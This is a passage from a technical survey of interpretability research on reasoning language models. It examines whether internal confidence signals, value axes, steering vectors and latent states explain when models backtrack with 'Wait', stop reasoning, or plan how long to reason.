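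Adding the critique vector also helped models find errors in written solutions. On one mathematical reasoning benchmark, it raised the share of errors they located by about 5%, and subtracting it lowered that share. Part of the gain could come from a greater tendency to flag errors in general, since the steered Qwen3-4B model also flagged errors in some correct solutions. But the combined score for faulty and correct solutions still improved. A direction that promotes "Wait" can therefore help models detect real mistakes, even if many individual "Wait"s are habitual.

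## Confidence as the condition for turning back or stopping

Ward and colleagues could make a distilled model backtrack by adding a direction, but they couldn't say what concept the direction represents. It may represent low confidence. On this account, a model turns back when its internal state indicates that the current approach is unlikely to succeed, and stops when it indicates that an answer is probably right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives evidence that internal confidence controls whether a model answers a factual question or declines to. It doesn't establish whether reasoning models use such a signal to trigger behaviours within a trace. Two later studies from the same year tested this more directly.

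### A value axis from guessing games

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for a similar internal estimate of whether the model's current approach will work. They needed text in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player, imitating Qwen3-8B, tries to guess a hidden rule.

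The player rewrites a series of paragraphs, with up to five attempts at each, and receives only +1 or −1 for each attempt. It discovers the rule between the second and sixth paragraphs, and from then on it succeeds on the first try. In one example, the rule is to include a dash, and the first paragraph after the discovery reads "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The +1 becomes certain once the player writes the dash, because the paragraph then meets the rule.

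The value axis is the average difference between the activations on the two sides of that point:

$$v = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big(\bar h^{\,c}_{\text{after}} - \bar h^{\,c}_{\text{before}}\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of conversations and each $\bar h$ is a mean over tokens in the first paragraph after the discovery. To score a new piece of text, the researchers average the cosine similarity between its activations and $v$.

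The axis separated "after" tokens from "before" tokens in games with 25 new rules, with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "after" token scores higher than a randomly chosen "before" token. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

This shows that the axis doesn't depend on particular rules, but it isn't strong evidence that the axis represents expected success. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, in both the new and original games, so a direction that partly encodes position would also do well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include quirks of how they built it. The logit lens is also inconclusive. The 30 tokens the axis promotes most include Chinese words for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", but the top two mean "other issues" and "omission".

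### What raises and lowers the value

Better evidence comes from other tasks. The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve 455 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. Its value score was higher on "yes" than on "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. The score just before the reply also separated problems where the model usually said yes from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.

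They then generated ten traces per problem and searched them for phrases such as "Wait", "Actually" and "Hold on". About 35% of the traces contained at least one. These traces had lower value scores than the others at the same distance from the start, and the score dropped sharply just before the backtracking phrase. Problem difficulty could explain the difference between traces, since harder problems might independently lower the score and cause more backtracking, but it can't so easily explain a sudden drop within one trace. They averaged the scores around places where the model did backtrack, so the averages don't show how often the score drops without backtracking.

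As expected, steering every token towards high value along the axis reduced the share of traces with a backtracking phrase and made the model more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. But high-value steering also made the model's code shorter, with fewer comments. Jiang and colleagues counted a trace as backtracking if it contained even one phrase such as "Wait", so shorter output could lower the share by itself. Counting phrases per 1,000 tokens would help separate the effect of confidence from that of brevity.

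The axis also responds to things other than errors. On 225 programming problems, correct solutions tended to score higher than corrupted ones. The gap was largest for shuffled lines (1.05 standard deviations), next largest for variable names replaced with single letters (0.69), and smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors. Renaming variables doesn't make a program wrong, so the axis must partly track how orderly the code looks.

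In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word. The value score on that word rose, and telling a copy to use its preferred word in variable names made it explain its code less. If this signal controls backtracking, something unrelated to whether the solution is right can raise it.

### One answer, proposed many times

Cheng and colleagues studied what they call answer proposals, which are sentences that arrive at an answer and where the model could plausibly end its reasoning. After a proposal, the model either commits to the answer or carries on. Their comparison therefore includes similar places where no "Wait" follows, which Troitskii and colleagues lacked.

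The researchers collected about 9,400 traces from Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They used a language model to pick out the proposals, and about 89% of its selections matched the researchers' labels.

On average, 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. The models proposed that answer about six times per trace, so they typically restated it five times before stopping. The average across all traces was about eight proposals, because traces with competing answers contained many more. A backtracking word immediately followed 52 to 62% of non-final proposals, but only 1 to 2% of final ones.

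### From a stated number to a direction

To measure confidence, Cheng and colleagues paused the model after a proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then read the probabilities of the ten digits and took the average:

$$c = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p(k).$$

If the model gives 7 and 9 a probability of one half each, $c$ is 8. The researchers split the proposals at the median of $c$ and subtracted the mean activation of 100 low-confidence cases from that of 100 high-confidence cases. They took these activations from the last token of the added sentence, where the model is about to write a digit, so the method does not use "Wait".

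They also computed a commitment direction by subtracting the mean activation at earlier proposals from the mean at final proposals. This is the more obvious way to find a direction that controls backtracking, because it is fitted to the behaviour itself.

The table shows how much backtracking and stated confidence changed between steering down and steering up along each direction. The researchers steered only the last token of a proposal when measuring backtracking, and the last token of the added sentence when measuring stated confidence.

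| Model | Direction | Change in probability of a backtracking word | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 58.5 points | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 55.6 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Confidence | 64.5 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Commitment | 64.1 points | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | Confidence | 74.4 points | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | Commitment | 81.4 points | 0.6 |

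The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was fitted to backtracking. But the commitment direction hardly changes the model's stated confidence. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 around the layers where the confidence direction works best.

One explanation is that confidence is computed earlier and influences the choice of the next word, while the commitment direction acts closer to that word. The logit lens supports this. In Olmo, the words it gives for the confidence direction run from "flawless" to "questionable", while those for the commitment direction run from "However" and "But" to the start of the marker that closes the reasoning. The confidence direction also affects backtracking most strongly in a band of middle layers, whereas the commitment direction remains effective through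 the last layers.

Cheng and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the direction might only distinguish late proposals from early ones. They matched the two groups by position, which removed 83% of the difference in position, and a direction fitted to the matched groups kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking. The confidence prompt might also only measure how likely "Wait" was at the end of the proposal. A direction fitted to that probability steered backtracking better than either of the other directions, but it too had little effect on stated confidence.

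Changing the wording of a proposal affects backtracking less consistently than steering along the internal direction. Replacing a mid-trace proposal with a confidently worded one changed the probability of a backtracking word by at most 6 percentage points, while full-strength steering lowered it by 48 to 71 points. But replacing a final proposal with a hedged one, such as "Perhaps the answer is X", raised the probability by 30 to 33 points. A model's own written doubts can therefore prompt it to go back, whatever caused them.

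Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, found a similar sensitivity when a model chooses between answering and calling a tool. They added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of the model's reasoning. Across nine models and two tasks, the doubtful sentence led to more tool calls than the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But the changes in tool use matched what the models could solve alone only 2 points better than chance. A confidence signal can therefore strongly affect behaviour without reliably showing when the model needs to check.

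### Effects on whole traces

To test whether the effect extended beyond the next word, Cheng and colleagues kept steering after a proposal and let the model finish. The table gives the average change across the three models for runs that started from a proposal before the last one.

| Steering | Remaining length | Further answer proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Towards high confidence | −1,323 tokens | −4.2 |
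| Towards low confidence | +2,511 tokens | +4.8 |

Overall accuracy changed by at most about one point, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it stable. When they doubled the strength of the low-confidence steering in Qwen3 32B, responses became extremely long and accuracy fell by 41 points.

The small overall change also combines two opposite effects, since extra confidence prevents some useful changes of answer and some harmful ones. On problems where the model had reached the right answer at least once, Olmo recovered from 16% of its wrong proposals without steering but only 11% with high-confidence steering. The rate fell by 1 and 3 points in the other two models. Steering also made Olmo and the distilled model slightly less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

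In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will come, so the researchers also steered weakly from the first token. This shortened responses by 8 to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's score on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, although with only 30 problems the uncertainty range includes no change. When the researchers waited 5,000 tokens before steering, average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.4 points, but responses were only 3 to 10% shorter. The researchers suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped.

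### The weak link between stated confidence and stopping

Stated confidence is only slightly higher at final proposals than at earlier ones, but it should be clearly higher if confidence decides when a model stops. The rank correlation between stated confidence and commitment was 0.15 across all proposals. It was 0.22 within individual traces, where differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the result.

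Even a perfect ordering would give a correlation of only 0.59 overall and 0.57 within traces, because commitment is a yes-or-no outcome and most proposals aren't final. The observed correlations are well under half of those limits. On traces that ended with a wrong answer, the overall correlation was 0.01.

The gap between steering and prediction likely exists because stated confidence doesn't vary much in normal use. Steering upwards raised it by only about one point before it reached the top of the scale, which suggests it was usually near 8. Steering downwards lowered it by three to five points, probably further than it usually falls.

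A model's stated confidence may also poorly reflect its internal signal. Cheng and colleagues projected the activations at each proposal onto the confidence direction, without steering, on a test set with about equal numbers of final and earlier proposals. The projection's correlation with commitment was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3, where the maximum possible was 0.87. On the same set, the correlation for stated confidence was only 0.33 in Olmo and 0.26 in Qwen3.

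In the distilled model, however, the projection did not correlate with commitment. It did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46), so in this model the direction seems to predict whether "Wait" comes next but not whether the reasoning is over. The researchers point out that the other two models went through reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the link between confidence and stopping. This matters for the earlier experiments by Troitskii and colleagues, Ward and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues, which all studied distilled models.

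### Correctness that models encode but don't fully use

A model's stated confidence could be poor even if its activations contain good information about whether an answer is right. To test for this information, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and identified the intermediate answer in each part. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, on the activations at the end of each part to predict whether its answer was correct.

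For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers with a predicted 80% chance of being correct were correct about 80% of the time. A probe trained on MATH worked almost as well on grade-school problems, but its AUROC fell to 0.63 on logic puzzles, so the signal wasn't fully general. Probes could also predict correctness before the model had finished writing the answer, though less accurately.

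Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the reasoning as soon as it gave an answer at least an 85% probability of being correct. This cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the model encodes correctness but doesn't make full use of it. The probe could be combining information that the model's later computation never brings together. Even so, the model often continues when its activations already indicate that the answer is right. About 77% of the intermediate answers in this model's MATH traces were correct, so most of its returns to earlier work can't have been responses to a wrong answer.

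*ReflCtrl*, whose suppression results appear in the previous section, concludes instead that uncertainty regulates reflection. The researchers projected activations at the end of the reasoning onto the same reflection direction at every layer and used the projections to predict whether the final answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.77 for the distilled Llama model and 0.85 for a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 0.56 for QwQ-32B. However, the test uses activations from after the reflection has ended, so it can't show what started it.

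Their other test measured entropy at the right moment, just before the model reflects. Entropy is high when the model spreads its next-token probability over many options. In 50,456 pairs of consecutive steps, entropy was 0.38 standard deviations higher in steps just before reflection than in other steps. With a difference of that size, a random step before reflection would have higher entropy than a random other step only about 61% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the entropy of a proposal and whether it was final. Uncertainty about the next word differs from doubt about an answer, since a model may be sure of its result but undecided about how to phrase the next sentence.

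In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to predict the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from any point in the reasoning trace. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses that also contained a large shift in the probe's predicted answer or its certainty. But the results were inconsistent on whether these shifts happened at the same time as the backtracking and realisations. Uncertainty may therefore make a whole response more prone to backtracking without triggering each instance.

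### Trigger, input or correlate

The steering results make it unlikely that confidence is only a correlate. Cheng and colleagues found their direction without using any backtracking labels, yet steering along it could make all three models backtrack more or less often. Oversteering can't easily account for this, because continuous steering from a mid-trace proposal shortened the remaining traces by roughly 300 to 750 tokens at just a tenth of the residual stream's average norm.

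Low confidence can't be the only trigger for turning back, because models re-check answers that they rate highly and that their activations mark as correct. Models also stop without being confident. Cheng and colleagues saw traces end with the model writing a phrase like "Given how much time I have spent" and settling for its current answer. They suggest that high confidence may be sufficient but not necessary for committing to an answer. But models restate the same answer so often that the confidence they normally reach seems unlikely to be sufficient.

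The results fit best if confidence is one of several inputs that affect whether a model turns back or stops. Others could include the prompt format and earlier hesitation words, which Hu and colleagues linked to "Wait", and the length of the trace so far. This would agree with Ward and colleagues' proposal that a model combines several weak signals. Nobody has compared Ward and colleagues' direction with the value axis or the confidence direction in the same model, so we don't know whether it is one of these confidence signals.

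Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report removing their confidence direction to see how much backtracking remains. If confidence is the main trigger, removing the direction should make the model about equally likely to write "Wait" after a shaky answer and a solid one. A second experiment could insert an arithmetic slip into an otherwise correct trace, as Phan and colleagues did, and track confidence token by token. A drop between the slip and the "Wait" would link confidence to error detection. If removing the direction at that point also prevented the correction, the model must need the signal to act on the error.

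## Separating when to reason from how to reason

Low confidence might determine when a model re-checks its work, but the model also has to know how to check it. Reasoning training could teach both, or it could teach only the timing and rely on skills the base model already has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by building a hybrid model, an approach they call constructive model diffing. They kept the base model's weights unchanged and added vectors that each produce one kind of reasoning step, plus a rule for when to apply them. If the hybrid comes close to the reasoning model's accuracy, the base model probably had most of the skills already.

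### Sorting sentences into kinds of step

Venhoff and colleagues first made a list of reasoning steps to reproduce. They took 430,122 sentences from a reasoning model's traces on 12,102 questions across many subjects, averaged the model's activations over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoder has only 5 to 15 features, depending on the model, compared with 32,768 in Troitskii and colleagues' crosscoder. At most three features can be active on a sentence, so each must cover a broad kind of sentence. OpenAI's o4-mini then named the features from examples. The ten categories for the smallest model include "Arithmetic Computation", "Stating Known Equations" and "Answer Declarations".

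The categories are fairly stable. Five training runs with different random seeds on a 7-billion-parameter model each gave 15 features, and on average 93% of them matched between runs. The names are less certain. A person who labelled the same 15 categories without seeing o4-mini's names matched eight of them fully, six partly and one not at all. The person tended to describe the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties") where o4-mini described a type of reasoning ("Applying Known Formulas"). Some categories may therefore reflect a sentence's topic as much as its role in the argument.

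To train the vectors, the researchers had the base model read the reasoning model's traces and marked every token that differed from the base model's own top prediction. They used the sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations to assign each of these disagreements to a category $c$. At those positions, they changed the base model's residual stream $h$ to

$$h + \alpha_c(h)\,v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the category's vector and $\alpha_c(h) \ge 0$ is a strength that a small network computes from $h$. Training adjusts the vectors and the network to make the reasoning model's actual next token as likely as possible.

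This procedure can find any direction that makes the base model write what the reasoning model wrote, including directions the base model never uses on its own. But as the preprint argues, 15 vectors can't store the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base model must supply the content of each step.

### One token through the hybrid model

Take the multiplication trace from the first section, at the point where the text reads "so the total is 404." With invented numbers, the hybrid would produce its next token like this:

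1. Both models read the text so far. The base model's top prediction is "So" and the reasoning model's is "Wait". Because they disagree, the rule turns steering on.
2. The sparse autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the strongest category, say "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins".
3. The small network reads the base model's activations and sets the strength to 5.
4. The base model's residual stream gets 5 times the check-in vector, and its remaining layers run as usual. "Wait" rises from 3% to 40%, and the hybrid writes it.
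5. At the next token the two models agree, so the base model continues unaided.

The hybrid doesn't copy the reasoning model's token. The vector may instead make it write "Let's check", or leave "So" on top.

In a real example, the problem asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $|ax^2+bx+c| \le 1$ for all $x$ from 0 to 1. A 32-billion-parameter hybrid first got 1, then backtracked without writing "Wait". It wrote that this "seems to be an underestimation", tried specific values and found the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model got the problem wrong.

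### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and each update makes the tokens in successful solutions more likely. The model learns only from its own text, whereas a distilled model learns from a stronger model's text, which can push it towards steps it would almost never have taken.

Venhoff and colleagues tested four models of each kind, plus QwQ-32B, whose training combined both methods. They measured the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovered:

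$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}.$$

Recovery was about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for the distilled ones. The table shows how often the hybrids steered on MATH500 and which category they used most.

| Reasoning model | Training | Tokens steered | Most used category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation |
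| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 4.9% | Substitution and computation |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 12.2% | Performing calculations |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 12.0% | Metacognitive self-prompts |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 12.5% | Restating the question |
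| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 12.9% | Problem restatement |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 22.7% | Arithmetic computation |

The distilled hybrids generally steered more often but recovered less, so a lack of interventions can't explain their low recovery. In the four models trained by reinforcement learning, none of the three most used categories on MATH500 or on grade-school problems is about checking or doubt. The 76% is therefore mostly a result about when to calculate, plan or state an answer, and provides little evidence about when to write "Wait".

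Other studies support the contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning, including Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B. The trained model's top choice for the next token differed from the base model's at only 1 to 4% of positions, and it was almost always among the base model's top five. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning changes a model's reasoning behaviour less than distillation does.

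But all four models in the reinforcement learning group come from one project and one family of base models, and all four distilled models imitate DeepSeek-R1, so some of the difference could come from these recipes. Distilling a model from the traces of Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the traces' style.

Venhoff and colleagues also found that the vectors reached a much lower training loss for the models trained by reinforcement learning. They present this as independent evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because poorly trained vectors would cause both a high loss and low recovery. The loss may also be lower because the base model already gave the right token a fair probability, as Akgül and colleagues' results suggest.

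### Testing the timing directly

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, the same vectors should fail when added in the wrong places. Venhoff and colleagues added them at random positions and recovered −8% of the gap in one test (the hybrid did worse than the base model alone) and 28% in another, compared with about 77% for the full method. This is the strongest evidence in the study that timing matters.

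The October 2025 preprint tested timing only indirectly, by keeping the steering but choosing the category at random. The test used QwQ-32B and its base model on MATH500.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| With one general vector only | 76.8% |
| With random directions in place of the category vectors | 77.2% |
| With categories chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
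| QwQ-32B | 86.4% |

All three ablated versions included the general vector, which the researchers had trained on whole stretches of reasoning. It captured stylistic features such as fuller explanations, and it recovered 58% of the gap on its own. Choosing the right category therefore mattered, but much of the preprint's headline result came from a general push towards the reasoning model's writing style.

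The preprint of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* made a broader claim than the final version. It concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use existing skills, and suggested that distillation might teach this too. The final version reaches the opposite conclusion about distillation. The preprint covered five pairs of base and reasoning models, four of them distilled, and emphasised that a hybrid could recover up to 91% of the performance gap while steering 12% of tokens. An earlier abstract of the paper already contrasted distillation with reinforcement learning, but counted five models trained by reinforcement learning, while the final version counts four and one mixed model.

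Part of the reversal may come from a change in method. In the preprint, the hybrid tried several steering strengths at each step and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore influenced the wording as well as the timing. The hybrids for the two larger distilled models recovered between 57% and 82% of the gap. In the final version, a trained network sets the steering strength.

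Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested timing by changing tokens instead of vectors. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems on a single try, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. As the base model wrote, they replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top predictions differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Conversely, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that inserting a small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's output can erase the gain from reinforcement learning.

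However, accuracy fell to 4.5% when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule that forced "Wait" wherever the base model began a section header right after a formula. The word isn't harmful in itself, since the trained model writes it about 5.7 times per response. But in 38 successful responses to problems the base model had failed, openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up only about 2% of the trained model's replacements, while three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. As a sharper test, Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the reflective replacements, where the trained model makes them, and comparing them with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

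### A borrowed trigger

The hybrid's rule runs the reasoning model alongside the base model to find where the two disagree. It doesn't identify what triggers a reasoning step inside either model. The reasoning model's preference for "Wait" at those points could come from one of Troitskii and colleagues' promoters, a drop in confidence, or a combination of signals, and the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

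The base model may contain some of the information about when to reason. Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's preferred token at positions where the base model's next-token entropy was high. Under greedy decoding, this matched the trained model's accuracy exactly on one 7-billion-parameter pair of base and trained models, and came close on the Open-Reasoner-Zero pair. Entropy can thus locate many of the places where a choice matters, but the trained model still has to supply the choice, which could be "Wait", "So" or a different equation.

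*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* used no timing rule. It trained one constant vector per layer and left the original weights unchanged. On two mathematics benchmarks, four base models with these vectors matched or sometimes exceeded the accuracy of fully trained versions. A constant vector can have different effects at different tokens, because the rest of the model's computation depends on the text. So the failure at random positions shows that vectors for specific steps need good timing, but it doesn't show that the base model can't time those steps itself.

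The opening of the response may matter as well. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, 2026) raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78% by fixing only the first two tokens of its response, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. If a hybrid gets much of its gain from steering the opening, steering at random positions would usually miss it, and so would fail even if later timing hardly mattered. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, forcing the trained model's usual first word recovered only 35% of the gain, and later choices added another 56%. Steering Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid only during its first sentence in one run, and only after it in another, would show how much each part contributes.

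### Why the distilled Llama model gains so little

Recovery was near zero for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which seems to suggest that distillation added new mechanisms. But Ward and colleagues caused backtracking in the same model using a direction from the base model, so distillation also appears to have reused an old representation.

Both can be true. Ward and colleagues added the base-derived direction to the distilled model, whose later layers turn it into "Wait", whereas the hybrid adds vectors to the base model, which may lack those later steps. In that case, distillation would have added a new mechanism that uses a representation the base model already had.

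Ward and colleagues counted backtracking words, while Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy. The three categories the Llama hybrid used most were restating the question and two kinds of calculation, so it could fail to gain accuracy for reasons unrelated to backtracking. A base model could also backtrack more without solving more problems.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be imperfect, in which case low recovery would understate what the base model can do. Several details make this a serious possibility for the Llama model:

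- **Earlier results were better.** The preprint's hybrid recovered 56% of the gap on grade-school problems, though only 3.5% on MATH500. It used a different prompt and let the reasoning model help choose each token.
- **The steering may have been weak.** The average strength on MATH500 was 0.26, against 2.2 to 5.0 for the other distilled models. The vectors can differ in length, so this comparison is rough.
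- **The training traces were short.** The researchers cut them off at 2,048 tokens, while distilled models often write much longer traces. The vectors may therefore have had few examples of late checks to learn from.

A more flexible intervention could test whether distillation installed new mechanisms. The case that it did would be much stronger if a large set of vectors, trained on complete traces, still left the Llama base model near its original accuracy.

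### Reasoning as movement among persistent states

A trigger feature would be active briefly before a cue such as "Wait". Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, instead describe reasoning as movement among a few internal states, each lasting several sentences. On this account, "Wait" could mark the move from a calculating state to a checking state, and no single feature would have to cause it.

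They took one activation vector per sentence from three distilled models, QwQ-32B and the corresponding base models, and compressed it to a shorter vector $z_t$ for sentence $t$. They then fitted a switching dynamical system, in which a hidden state $s_t$ determines how $z_t$ changes:

$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = T_{ij}, \qquad z_{t+1} = A_{s_t}z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t.$$

$T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Each state has its own matrix $A$ and offset $b$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The fitting procedure uses no reasoning labels, yet some states correspond to recognisable stages. In the smallest distilled model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that another language model had labelled as managing uncertainty and 68% of those it had labelled as self-checking.

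On grade-school problems that both models solved, a state lasted 8.7 sentences on average in the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.9 in its base model, so the distilled model's higher accuracy can't be the only explanation for the difference. But distilled models did not consistently stay in a state longer. Averaged over four benchmarks, the probability of staying in the same state was 0.77 for this distilled model and 0.78 for its base model. In every pair, however, the distilled model's transitions were less like random switching than the base model's.

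Harrasse and colleagues found that the switching system predicted the next vector better than a single linear rule when the sentences in each trace were in their real order. When they shuffled the sentences, the states became shorter and the system predicted worse than the single rule. In all six comparisons they report on grade-school problems and MATH-500, the system's advantage with the real order was smaller in the distilled model than in its base model. The switching description seems to fit both kinds of model, but by this measure it is no more useful for the ones trained to reason.

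Their state-swap test asks whether the states are interchangeable. They kept the fitted rules fixed but shuffled which rule belonged to which state, and measured the loss of predictive fit:

$$\Delta = R^2_{\text{original}} - \overline{R^2_{\text{shuffled}}}.$$

Suppose $z$ rises by 1 per sentence in a calculating state and falls by 1 in a checking state. If we swap these two rules, every prediction is off by 2. Harrasse and colleagues found a substantial drop after swapping in every model and benchmark, with larger drops in later layers.

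The swap takes place inside the fitted system and doesn't change how the language model runs, although it is described as a causal intervention. Almost any set of distinct rules fitted to data will predict worse if their labels are mixed up. The test shows that the states describe different patterns of change, but not that the language model uses them to generate text.

In a second experiment, which did change the model's behaviour, the researchers shifted a base model's activations every 20 tokens towards the state that the reasoning model would most likely enter next. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Given eight new attempts with these shifts, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 60% of the grade-school problems in this set at least once, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 46%.

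The baseline of zero exaggerates the effect because the researchers selected problems that the model had already failed eight times. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time, and at least one of eight new unsteered tries will then succeed about 34% of the time. A fair comparison needs new unsteered tries and, preferably, tries steered by the same amount in random directions.

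Even if the states are real, the fitted system can't explain when a model goes back to check its work. Its transition probabilities depend only on the current state, so an arithmetic slip in the last sentence doesn't change the chance of entering a checking state. Making $T_{ij}$ depend on $z_t$ would allow such an effect, and researchers could then test whether low confidence or an active promoter predicts the transition. A stronger test would swap states inside the language model. At a sentence boundary before "Wait", an experimenter could replace the component of the activations that marks the current state with its value from an uninterrupted calculation, then see whether the model still checks its work.

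## What the prompt and the opening words reveal before reasoning begins

Some evidence suggests that a model's activations at the end of the prompt predict whether it will reason step by step, which would mean this can be determined while the model processes the question. There is also evidence that changing the first few words of the response changes what follows, which suggests that it can be determined later too.

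### Predicting how long a model will reason

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the question alone predicts how long a model will reason. They had four distilled Qwen models and QwQ-32B solve problems from the MATH dataset. They recorded the residual stream at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written a word, and trained a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from it. On held-out problems, predicted and actual lengths correlated above 0.8, and later layers generally predicted better. The highest correlation they highlight for a Qwen model is 0.84, which corresponds to about 70% of the variation in length. The result was similar for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in Troitskii and colleagues' study.

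The researchers then looked for an activation direction underlying these predictions. For each difficulty level from 2 to 5, they subtracted the mean activation on the easiest problems from the mean at that level. The four resulting vectors pointed almost the same way, with cosine similarities of around 0.99, and were longer for harder problems. The researchers used the average of the four as the steering direction. The table shows the effect of steering on GPQA Diamond at strengths of −0.2, 0 and 0.2.

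| Model | Reasoning tokens at −0.2 / 0 / 0.2 | Accuracy at −0.2 / 0 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 / 6,998 / 8,380 | 5.7% / 33.9% / 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 / 6,366 / 5,137 | 15.4% / 50.8% / 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 / 5,881 / 7,274 | 17.4% / 55.8% / 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 / 8,088 / 9,863 | 48.4% / 60.6% / 55.9% |

Steering down shortened the reasoning in all four models and lowered accuracy. Steering up lengthened it in three of them but shortened it in the 14-billion-parameter model. The direction seems to work mainly through the token that closes the reasoning, because steering down raised that token's logit far more than those of random tokens. Sheng and colleagues also report that steering up favoured "Wait", but the change was less than one ten-millionth, too small to matter.

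They conclude that models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. The steering doesn't quite test this, because they added the vector at every layer and position, including throughout the trace. It shows that the direction influences when the model stops, but not that its value at the end of the prompt determines the length. Steering only during the question, and not while the model writes, would be a more direct test.

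The probe could also be detecting the problem's topic or difficulty, which would predict length even if the model had no plan. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in ordinary chat models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A linear probe on the last prompt token reduced the error to 42.3. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary, without any activations, had an error of 50.5, so surface features accounted for half of the probe's improvement.

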